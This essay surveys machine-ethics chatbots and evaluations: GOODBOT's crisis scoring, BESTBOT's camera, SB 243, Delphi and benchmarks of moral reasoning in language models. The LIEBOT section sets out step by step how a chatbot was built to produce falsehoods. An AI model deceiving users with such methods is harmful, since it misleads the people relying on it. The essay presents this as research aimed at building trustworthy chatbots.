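Bendel calls GOODBOT a "simple moral machine". He claims only that a machine can adopt part of human morality, such as rules and prohibitions, not that GOODBOT had a morality like a person's. The seven rules were mainly instructions to the designers about what to build, and the designers also decided which rule took priority in an emergency. In Moor's terms, GOODBOT was therefore an implicit ethical agent, like the cash machine.

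### From follow-up questions to an emergency number

GOODBOT ran on Verbot, a free program for building chatbots, and started by asking the user's name, age, gender, place of residence and circumstances. Some combinations of age and work situation were enough to classify a user as critical from the start. The program then stopped asking questions and scored everything the user typed.

To score the user's remarks, the students wrote a knowledge base of words and sentences, including "suicide", "I have lost my job" and "I want to kill myself". A match added points, and neutral remarks had no effect. As the total rose, GOODBOT went through three levels. On the first two it asked further questions and tried to calm or cheer up the user, and on the third it referred the user to an emergency service.

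This example follows one constructed conversation through the levels. The scores are invented, as are the thresholds of 3, 6 and 10 points.

| What the user enters | Points | Total | GOODBOT's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| His age and work situation, in the opening questions | 1 | 1 | Chats normally |
| "I have lost my job" | 3 | 4 | Level 1: asks what happened |
| "It was at a bakery" | 0 | 4 | Stays on level 1 |
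| "I feel worthless" | 3 | 7 | Level 2: tries to console him |
| "I want to kill myself" | 6 | 13 | Level 3: gives an emergency number and asks him to call it |

Adding up points works when a user reveals his trouble gradually. But if this user had typed the last sentence first, his total would have been 7, and GOODBOT would only have tried to console him. The designers could prevent this by giving the sentence 10 points, enough to trigger the third level by itself.

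The program could still make mistakes because it looked for stored phrases, much as ELIZA looked for keywords. Suppose a user writes, "I've given my dog to the neighbours and paid the rent to the end of the month. Nobody will have to worry about me any more." A friend would be alarmed, but the message may contain none of the stored phrases and score zero. A pupil who asks for help with an essay on suicide in *Romeo and Juliet* could trigger a false alarm. If the word "suicide" is worth 5 points, her second message containing it brings up the emergency number. It makes sense to set the thresholds low, because a false alarm would only briefly annoy the pupil, while the first user could die if the program misses his message. But even a low threshold would not help him if his score is zero.

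The emergency number also had to be right for the user's country, which Bendel wanted GOODBOT to identify from the user's IP address. According to the Heise article, other chatbots gave out hotline numbers without this check, and the wrong information could be fatal. However, GOODBOT could make little use of the feature because it ran on a single computer without a connection to the Web. In Bendel's chapter, GOODBOT gave out a number at the third level, while in the Heise article it offered to open a hotline's website if there was an internet connection.

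Neither account reports a trial with users, or figures for how many distressed messages the program missed and how many harmless ones it flagged. Bendel had asked for systematic tests of the prototype in 2013, and in 2016 he still wanted extensive testing before anyone used such a program where errors could have serious consequences. He was satisfied that the project had shown a simple moral machine was possible. That is a reasonable claim for a student prototype, but it doesn't show whether GOODBOT would have helped the young person he had imagined.

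### LIEBOT, a chatbot that produced falsehoods

Bendel then reversed GOODBOT's fourth rule. LIEBOT, which his student Kevin Schwegler programmed in 2016, was supposed to say false things systematically so that researchers could study how machines might mislead people. Bendel calls such programs Munchausen machines, after the baron famous for his tall tales. A milder example is a weather report that gives Basel's temperature as 20 degrees instead of 19 to attract tourists.

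Bendel, Schwegler and Richards (2016), in *The LIEBOT Project*, list ten strategies, most of which LIEBOT used. They include negating a statement, changing its tense, leaving something out and manipulating the user's question. One of the more elaborate strategies replaces a word with a distant relative from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning:

1. LIEBOT starts with a word from a true statement, such as "car".
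2. It moves up two levels to broader terms, first "motor vehicle" and then "self-propelled vehicle".
3. It picks a different branch at random and moves down two levels, for example through "locomotive" to "electric locomotive".

An earlier version moved up only one level, but the new word was often too similar to the old one to make an interesting lie.

Another procedure used the search engine Yahoo. When a user asked who the president of the United States was, LIEBOT looked up the answer, Barack Obama, and then searched for his name. Yahoo listed other people whom users also searched for, and LIEBOT replied with one of them, Donald Trump, which was false in the summer of 2016.

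Some of these procedures could produce a true answer by accident, as Bendel and his co-authors acknowledge. If a user asked for a drink that contains caffeine, LIEBOT could find "coffee", replace it with the related word "tea", and give another correct answer, because it did not necessarily check that the new answer was wrong.

The computer scientist Raúl Rojas argued that robots cannot lie because they do not know the truth. Bendel and his co-authors replied by asking what else we should call it when a machine intentionally distorts the truth. A better answer appeared later on Bendel's blog, Robophilosophy: the intention was programmed in, and LIEBOT lied, in a way, on behalf of its creators. A company that built a dishonest weather report would be responsible for the deception whether or not the software could be said to lie. LIEBOT itself probably deceived few people, since its name revealed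 that it lied and its cartoon avatar grew a long nose like Pinocchio's.

The project was meant to help developers build trustworthy chatbots, for instance by using reliable sources and protecting stored knowledge from attack. The 2016 paper describes how LIEBOT worked but reports no experiment on whether people could spot its falsehoods. Bendel's *Das LIEBOT-Projekt* (2020) explains that the program didn't last because some of the online services it depended on disappeared and there was no budget for repairs.

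### BESTBOT and the camera

BESTBOT, which Bendel's team began in 2018, returned to helping users in distress. GOODBOT processed only what users typed, so it could not have detected that someone who wrote "I'm fine" was crying. BESTBOT also used a camera and software that estimated emotions from the user's face. Bendel (2018) planned for the program to compare the face with the text. The conversation could continue normally unless the two contradicted each other, in which case BESTBOT would have to respond.

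The finished prototype asked users about such contradictions and could escalate as far as an emergency number. The Decoder's *The chatbot dilemma* reports that it gave users' words priority over their facial expressions. This protects people from being treated as sad because they are squinting at the screen, but it also limits the camera's use for those it could help most, people who hide their distress in words. The camera could also miss distress that doesn't show on the face, since the user who had given away his dog might look calm.

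The camera conflicted with the rule against spying. A face can reveal a user's identity, because many people have photographs of themselves on social media. Bendel also warned that repeated readings of someone's emotions could form a personality profile. The user would often be at home, where people expect privacy, and would not know who received the data. Bendel thought operators should explain the analysis, but he expected some to resist because users might then switch off the camera. He suggested that BESTBOT could explain the risks itself during the conversation.

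The prototype asked for consent, explained how it would use the data and let users delete everything. One of its twelve rules forbade it to pass data to third parties. The team had not yet implemented two others, on staying objective and on disclosing when sources disagree. These are good safeguards, but they depend on whoever runs the system. Bendel told The Decoder that large companies were very unlikely to give their customers the same freedom, and that a seemingly moral machine could conceal an immoral one. Users who agree to be monitored for signs of despair may not realise that the same software could help someone sell them things when they are low.

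Bendel, Studer and Richards (2019), in *The Bestbot project*, say that text analysis and facial recognition "have proven to be powerful tools for problem identification". Their abstract gives no figures to support this, and the university's record lists the chapter as not peer-reviewed. Testing the claim would require comparing BESTBOT with and without its camera, to see how many more people in distress it identifies with the camera and how many contented people it troubles as a result.

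Bendel later moved to large language models. For her thesis at his school, Myriam Rellstab gave OpenAI's GPT-4o written instructions and a collection of rules for polite behaviour online. The resulting chatbot, Miss Tammy, was meant to calm conflicts between pupils. The blog Robophilosophy reports that it did better than the unmodified GPT-4o in tests with 14- to 16-year-olds, but gives no scores. Rules written in advance still guided the program, but it no longer needed a stored phrase for every situation. The blog also says that GOODBOT's approach of offering support and then an emergency number still seems effective.

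### Legal duties on companion chatbots

Lawmakers have since made some of Bendel's rules legal obligations. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, took effect in January 2026. It covers companion chatbots, which it defines roughly as programs that give humanlike replies and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. It exempts chatbots used only for customer service, although Bendel had wanted commercial websites to use GOODBOT's functions too.

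| Subject | GOODBOT | SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
| Being a machine | Always makes this clear | The operator must say so if a reasonable person could be misled, and must always tell users it knows are minors |
| Risk of suicide | Asks questions, consoles, then refers the user to an emergency service | The operator must have a protocol that includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service |
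| Long conversations | Brings the user back to reality after some time | Users known to be minors must get a reminder to take a break at least every three hours |
| Records | Evaluates chats only to improve its replies | From July 2027, the operator must report each year how many crisis referrals it made, without identifying users |

The crisis duty resembles GOODBOT's third level but does not require the gentler steps before it. Operators must also work out how to recognise when somebody has expressed suicidal thoughts. A list of phrases would catch "I want to kill myself" but could miss the message about the dog, so the legal requirement to have a procedure does not show that phrase matching is adequate. SB 243 does require evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts, but the published accounts of GOODBOT contain little evidence that an operator could cite.

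The number of referrals in the annual reports will not show how many users needed help and did not get it. The number will be high if a program refers every pupil with an essay on *Romeo and Juliet*, and low if it misses most people in danger.

China's rules on human-like interaction services have been in force since July 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft in December 2025, whose wording could still change before the rules took effect. The draft went further than California. It required providers to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service. If a user explicitly threatened suicide, a staff member had to take over the conversation and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

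A human takeover would add a fourth level to GOODBOT's three. Bendel discussed a similar idea in 2013, an automatic emergency call to the police, but his blog warns that it poses many risks and may be hard to manage with millions of users. It also makes false alarms more harmful, because the pupil with the essay might now have to explain herself to frightened parents. A provider could reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but would then miss more people in danger. Assessing everyone's emotions might find some of those people, but it would require the constant observation that worried Bendel about BESTBOT.

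## Which limits later systems removed

GOODBOT could react only to phrases that its designers had stored. Language models, neural networks trained on very large amounts of text, removed this limit because they accept any message, even one that no programmer foresaw. The early systems had four other limits: each covered few situations, most handled context badly, nobody could say for certain whose moral judgement they should follow, and their tests were small.

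### Delphi and its 1.7 million judgements

Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021, judged acts, as the early systems had. A visitor who typed "helping a friend" got the answer "it's good", while "helping a friend spread fake news" got "it's bad". *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) describes how the team pooled four existing collections of judgements by crowdworkers, people who do short paid tasks online, into 1.7 million examples and trained a language model to predict the judgement from a description of the act. The model had already learned to answer common-sense questions, which helps because moral judgements often depend on facts. For example, asking a child to touch a socket with a coin is wrong because the child could get an electric shock.

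Delphi needed none of the hand encoding that Truth-Teller and MedEthEx required, and it covered far more kinds of situation than either.

The journal article *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Delphi was 92.8 per cent accurate on examples it had not seen in training, compared with 79.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4. The comparison favours Delphi, because GPT-4 received no sample judgements, and the older GPT-3 improved from 60.2 to 82.8 per cent when it received some. The measure was also fairly lenient. Three crowdworkers voted on whether each of 1,000 answers was plausible, and an answer could be plausible without being the one they would have given.

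Delphi already reached 86.9 per cent after training on fewer than 2,000 examples, a thousandth of the total. Much of what it needed must therefore have come from the underlying model's training text and questions, which nobody had chosen as a guide to morals.

### How Delphi handled context

Extra detail made Rzepka and Araki's searches less reliable, but Delphi could use it. It labelled killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations that added context to simple acts. When the context changed people's judgement, Delphi's judgement always moved in the same direction, and in 74.5 per cent of cases it also moved by the right amount.

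Visitors to the website soon found stranger answers. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi answered that spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children was okay, but that spending $15 billion was wasteful. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us* reports that Delphi labeled becoming a robot "bad" but becoming a cyborg "acceptable". Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reports that the team admitted Delphi had trouble with unlawful acts, such as running a red light in a hurry. Some visitors got it to give answers that were racist or approved of genocide, and within days the website carried a disclaimer.

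Rzepka and Araki's program at least gave no verdict when it found fewer than three matches. Delphi had a label for acts that are up to the individual but none for acts it could not judge, so visitors got the same kind of short, confident answer about cyborgs as about helping a friend.

### Whose judgement does a learned model follow?

Jiang and colleagues wanted Delphi to learn from people at large rather than from moral authorities, partly to reduce the influence of the researchers' own values. Rzepka and Araki had hoped to do much the same with the Web. Delphi and the later JETHICS test both improve on a word search because people judge each act directly.

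Most of Delphi's crowdworkers, however, were educated white Americans. Delphi correctly distinguished France, where a kiss on the cheek is a normal greeting, from Vietnam, where it is rude. But it labelled eating with the left hand as normal in India, where many people find it offensive.

To measure prejudice in Delphi, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 descriptions of people into 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3 per cent of them overall, but with about 6 per cent of those that described people by wealth or class. When the team changed "have the right" to "should have the right", overall disagreement fell to 0.2 per cent, so in some of the original errors Delphi may have been describing an unjust world rather than approving of it. The team also trained a second version with corrected answers to visitors'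 questions, many of them about race and gender, which disagreed with 0.7 per cent of the original statements. The correction was worthwhile, but the researchers had to decide which of the crowd's judgements needed it.

Critics also questioned whether all the training examples were moral judgements. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) cites two of Delphi's answers. Delphi called drinking soy milk "bad" for someone with a soy allergy, and told a Mormon not to drink coffee. The first is medical advice and the second a religious rule. The critics add that nobody knows what a representative sample of moral situations would look like, so nobody can show that the 1.7 million examples are representative.

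Jiang and colleagues included such judgements deliberately, citing work in moral psychology that finds no clear boundary between moral and social norms. That is a fair defence of a program that predicts what people will say, but a weak one for an adviser, because a user needs to know why she shouldn't do something. The warning about soy applies to anyone with the allergy, but the rule about coffee is a reason only for those who accept the religion. Jiang and colleagues do not claim that Delphi is ready to guide anyone's decisions.

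### Noticing what a scenario does not highlight

A program that accepts ordinary sentences can still depend on its user to pick out what matters. If an engineer's long account of a school roof's tiles and gutters mentions a broken fire alarm halfway through, a language model still has to recognise that the alarm is important.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in six language models from 2024 and early 2025. Each model read a scenario, listed its morally relevant features, weighted them, gave reasons, reached a judgement and named any further information that would help. Human volunteers did the same. Nearly 600 online assessors compared pairs of answers in each of two experiments, without seeing an official list of the right features.

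The first experiment used 12 scenarios from earlier research, which mostly make the moral issue obvious. For the second, the researchers started with unpublished stories, removed morally loaded language and left the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. They estimated each model's advantage over the human answers as a number, β. In their statistical model, the chance that an assessor prefers the model's answer is

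1 / (1 + e^−β)

so a β of 0 means an even chance. The table converts their estimates for the first task, identifying the relevant features, into these chances.

| Model | Published scenarios | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
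| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Four models beat the human answers on the familiar scenarios, but none did on the new ones. The differences are modest, since even Claude 3.7 Sonnet would win about two in five comparisons. The models did better on later tasks, where none differed significantly from people in giving reasons or reaching a conclusion, and Gemini 1.5 Flash was better than people at naming missing information.

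Several people answered each scenario and the researchers selected the best answer, but they used each model's first answer. This made the human answers better than typical ones, but it applied to both experiments, so it does not explain why the models lost their advantage in the second. The moral content of the second experiment's scenarios was harder to identify, and the scenarios were also new to the models, which may have been trained on the earlier, published ones. Kilov and colleagues think both changes mattered, but their design can't separate the effects.

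The second experiment also included professional philosophers, whose answers did no better than other people's. Perhaps training in philosophy doesn't help people notice what matters. The assessors may also have failed to reward important features that they had overlooked themselves.

### Deriving a precept and applying it

Kilov and colleagues object that Delphi models common verdicts, which doesn't show that it can reason. A program that perfectly predicted people's answers to arithmetic questions would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller. Other researchers have therefore started to grade a system's reasoning as well as its answers.

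*Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues, 2025) splits moral reasoning into two steps. In one scenario, a doctor learns that a terminally ill patient wants help to die. The model receives a value, such as sanctity, and must first derive a precept for this situation, perhaps that the doctor should uphold the sanctity of life. It must then decide whether helping the patient would violate that precept. The first step resembles what McLaren called operationalization, which he had thought too hard to program directly.

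The study tested 18 openly available models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3, Phi and Qwen 2.5 families. Some of the results are for reasoning that the models wrote themselves.

| Model | Acceptable when deriving a precept | Acceptable when applying it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 80% | 98% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion parameters | 70% | 97% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 47% | 90% |

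All but one of the 18 models did worse at deriving precepts than at applying them. The exception, the smallest Llama, was poor at both. But another language model did the grading, and it agreed with human graders only 75 per cent of the time. A score of 98 per cent from it therefore can't be taken literally, and some of the gap between the two steps could be because it grades one more strictly.

In another part of the benchmark, the models graded prepared reasoning and the researchers compared their grades with people's. The scores were again lower for deriving precepts (at most 42 per cent) than for applying them (up to 71 per cent). The comparison is uneven because the first task offered five possible grades and the second only two, so guessing would score about 20 per cent on the first and 50 per cent on the second. Deriving precepts is plausibly harder, but the evidence for this is weaker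 than the scores in the table make it look.

Galatolo and colleagues left out "reasoning models", which write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer, because the steps looked to them more like a stream of consciousness than proper reasoning. Yet such models did better in *Auditing the Ethical Logic of Generative AI Models* (Neuman, Coleman and colleagues, 2025), which tested GPT-4o, LLaMA 3.1, Perplexity, Claude 3.5, Gemini 2, Mistral 7B and DeepSeek R1. The seven systems mostly reached the same decisions but differed in how rigorously they explained them and which moral considerations they put first, so a test that recorded only verdicts would have found little difference between them.

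### Larger tests with old gaps

Five ethicists graded Truth-Teller, and seven students set the standard for Rzepka and Araki's 68 acts. Researchers can now test a model on far more cases than these early projects used. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral competence of language models. One of those papers used more than 97,000 versions of the trolley problem, though another still relied on eight medical cases.

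| What the paper did | Papers out of 69 |
|---|---|
| Asked for verdicts | 68 |
| Used a fixed set of cases | 66 |
| Compared answers with a reference standard | 52 |
| Asked for justifications | 33 |
| Checked whether similar cases got consistent answers | 28 |
| Tested whether the model knew when it needed more information | 3 |
| Gave the model raw information to search for moral features | 1 |

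A fixed set of cases creates a problem that the Andersons never had, because a published test may end up in the text on which developers train the next model. A high score could then partly reflect memory. Many of the cases are also artificial dilemmas, and nearly all arrive with the relevant facts already selected. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99 per cent of the work for the model and grading it on the rest. (The survey shares its three authors with the study by Kilov and colleagues, so the two are not independent confirmations of each other.)

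Context also remains difficult. Snoswell and colleagues describe the findings on consistency as discouraging, and Kilov and colleagues cite some experiments in which rewording a case reversed a model's verdict without changing anything morally relevant. Rewording could not change MedEthEx's verdict once it had its numbers, although two nurses who described the same patient differently might have entered different numbers.

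Most papers still score a model by how well it agrees with people, usually crowdworkers or experts. Snoswell and colleagues reject this for the many moral questions on which reasonable people disagree. They would instead check whether the model's verdicts stay within an acceptable range, whether it can justify them, whether it treats similar cases alike and whether its mistakes are understandable. This is a better standard for an adviser in a society with several moral outlooks, but somebody still has to set the acceptable range. Galatolo and colleagues similarly want an assistant to work with values from "the relevant moral authorities", but they don't specify who these are.

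### Stated reasons and actual ones

Users of MedEthEx and SIROCCO could trace the output to a past case. A language model will also give reasons when asked, often better written than the early programs' output, but those reasons are newly generated text and may not be what determined the verdict. For example, it may cite a patient's fear of medicines when the verdict depended on something else, such as the wording of the question.

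None of the 69 papers in the survey by Snoswell and colleagues checked whether a model's justifications were the actual reasons for its verdicts. Twenty-seven judged the quality of the reasoning, but a model can give a persuasive justification for a verdict that had another cause. A simple check would be to remove the fact the model cites. If it recommends persuading a patient because he is afraid, a tester could describe the same patient without the fear. An unchanged verdict would suggest that the fear had not decided it, or that the model had a second, unstated reason.

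Language models, like people, invent reasons after the event, so a reader cannot use those reasons to check how the model got from inputs to answer. A written rule allowed that check, though the check's usefulness depended on whether somebody had described the case correctly.

### A customer-service chatbot with learned rules

Some researchers have tried to have a program learn rules that people can still read. *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2019) proposes a customer-service chatbot that avoids unethical answers. Companies' codes of conduct demand honesty but seldom specify what counts as dishonest in a conversation about a slimming product. The chatbot would learn the more detailed rules from examples.

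It combines answer set programming with inductive logic programming, which the Andersons had also used. In answer set programming, the programmer writes rules that hold unless there is evidence of an exception, and a solver uses them to compute conclusions that are consistent with one another. Inductive logic programming supplies new rules. A trainer types in questions and answers and marks each answer as ethical or not, and the program revises its rules after each example. The paper works through six examples.

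| Answer about a product | Trainer's verdict | An answer is now unethical if |
|---|---|---|
| Calls it a healthy way to lose weight, without evidence | Unethical | It is any answer at all |
| Makes a claim that has evidence | Acceptable | It lacks evidence |
| Says customers will get fat without it, which exploits emotions and spreads a false belief | Unethical | No change |
| Exploits emotions but spreads no false belief | Acceptable | It lacks evidence, or it spreads a false belief |
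| Does neither | Acceptable | No change |
| Does both | Unethical | It lacks evidence, or it both spreads a false belief and exploits emotions |

Anyone at the company can read the final rule and find two faults in it, whereas nobody could find such faults by reading Delphi. First, the program learns from the fourth example that exploiting emotions is acceptable as long as no false belief is involved, but Dyoub and colleagues write that it is unethical to manipulate customers by evoking fear or sadness. Second, the last revision weakens the rule unnecessarily. The previous version already classified the sixth answer as unethical, but the new one no longer prohibits a salesman from calmly spreading a false belief, though a separate starting rule against incorrect information might still do so.

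The earlier encoding problem recurs here. The rule applies only once something has established that an answer "exploits emotions", and converting a sentence into logical notation does not establish that. Dyoub and colleagues ran the learning program on a small set of examples and left testing in real conversations for later.

Jiang and colleagues built a larger hybrid by adding rules to Delphi. For an act such as "mass genocide for greater good", DelphiHYBRID works in four steps:

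1. It rephrases the description and splits it into parts, such as "mass genocide" and "achieve a greater good".
2. It collects Delphi's judgements of the whole act, the paraphrases and the parts, and adds judgements from rules such as "do not kill". The rules are based on ten principles of the philosopher Bernard Gert.
3. It links judgements that contradict one another.
4. A solver looks for the best consistent set, giving Delphi's judgements of the whole act and its paraphrases three times the weight of the others. The majority in that set decides the result, which in this case is negative.

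Reported accuracy rose by 3.7 per cent on difficult questions from visitors to the website and fell by 2.0 per cent on ordinary examples. That trade is worthwhile if the difficult questions include ones about genocide. A reader can also see which judgements the solver rejected and change a rule. But Delphi still supplies many of the judgements, and the diagram does not show how it arrived at them. Jiang and colleagues say they chose Gert's principles to show that the method works, without endorsing them, so the hybrid leaves the question of moral authority to whoever picks the rules.

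### Influence and resemblance

The early systems anticipated many later ideas, but later researchers may not have got the ideas from them. The clearest evidence of influence here is in the paper by Dyoub and colleagues, which discusses MedEthEx, EthEl and GenEth and uses the same kind of learning as they do. It also repeats the Andersons' argument that this method suits ethics because examples are scarce. However, it inaccurately describes MedEthEx and EthEl as adding up weighted duties, a method the Andersons had rejected.

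Shared authors are also evidence of a connection between earlier and later work, even without a citation. Rzepka, who had searched the Web for moral judgements since 2005, helped to create the JETHICS test for language models.

There is less evidence that Delphi drew on the early programs. Jiang and colleagues knew some of the field's earlier work, since their 2025 article cites Susan Anderson's essay on Asimov's laws and a book on moral machines by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, but the article cites none of the early programs. Delphi closely resembles Rzepka and Araki's program, as both take a short description of an act and return what ordinary people would think of it. However, Jiang and colleagues trace their method to John Rawls's 1951 proposal to collect many people's judgements of particular cases and look for the principles behind them. The Andersons also took the idea of reflective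 equilibrium from Rawls, so part of what GenEth and Delphi have in common may come from him.
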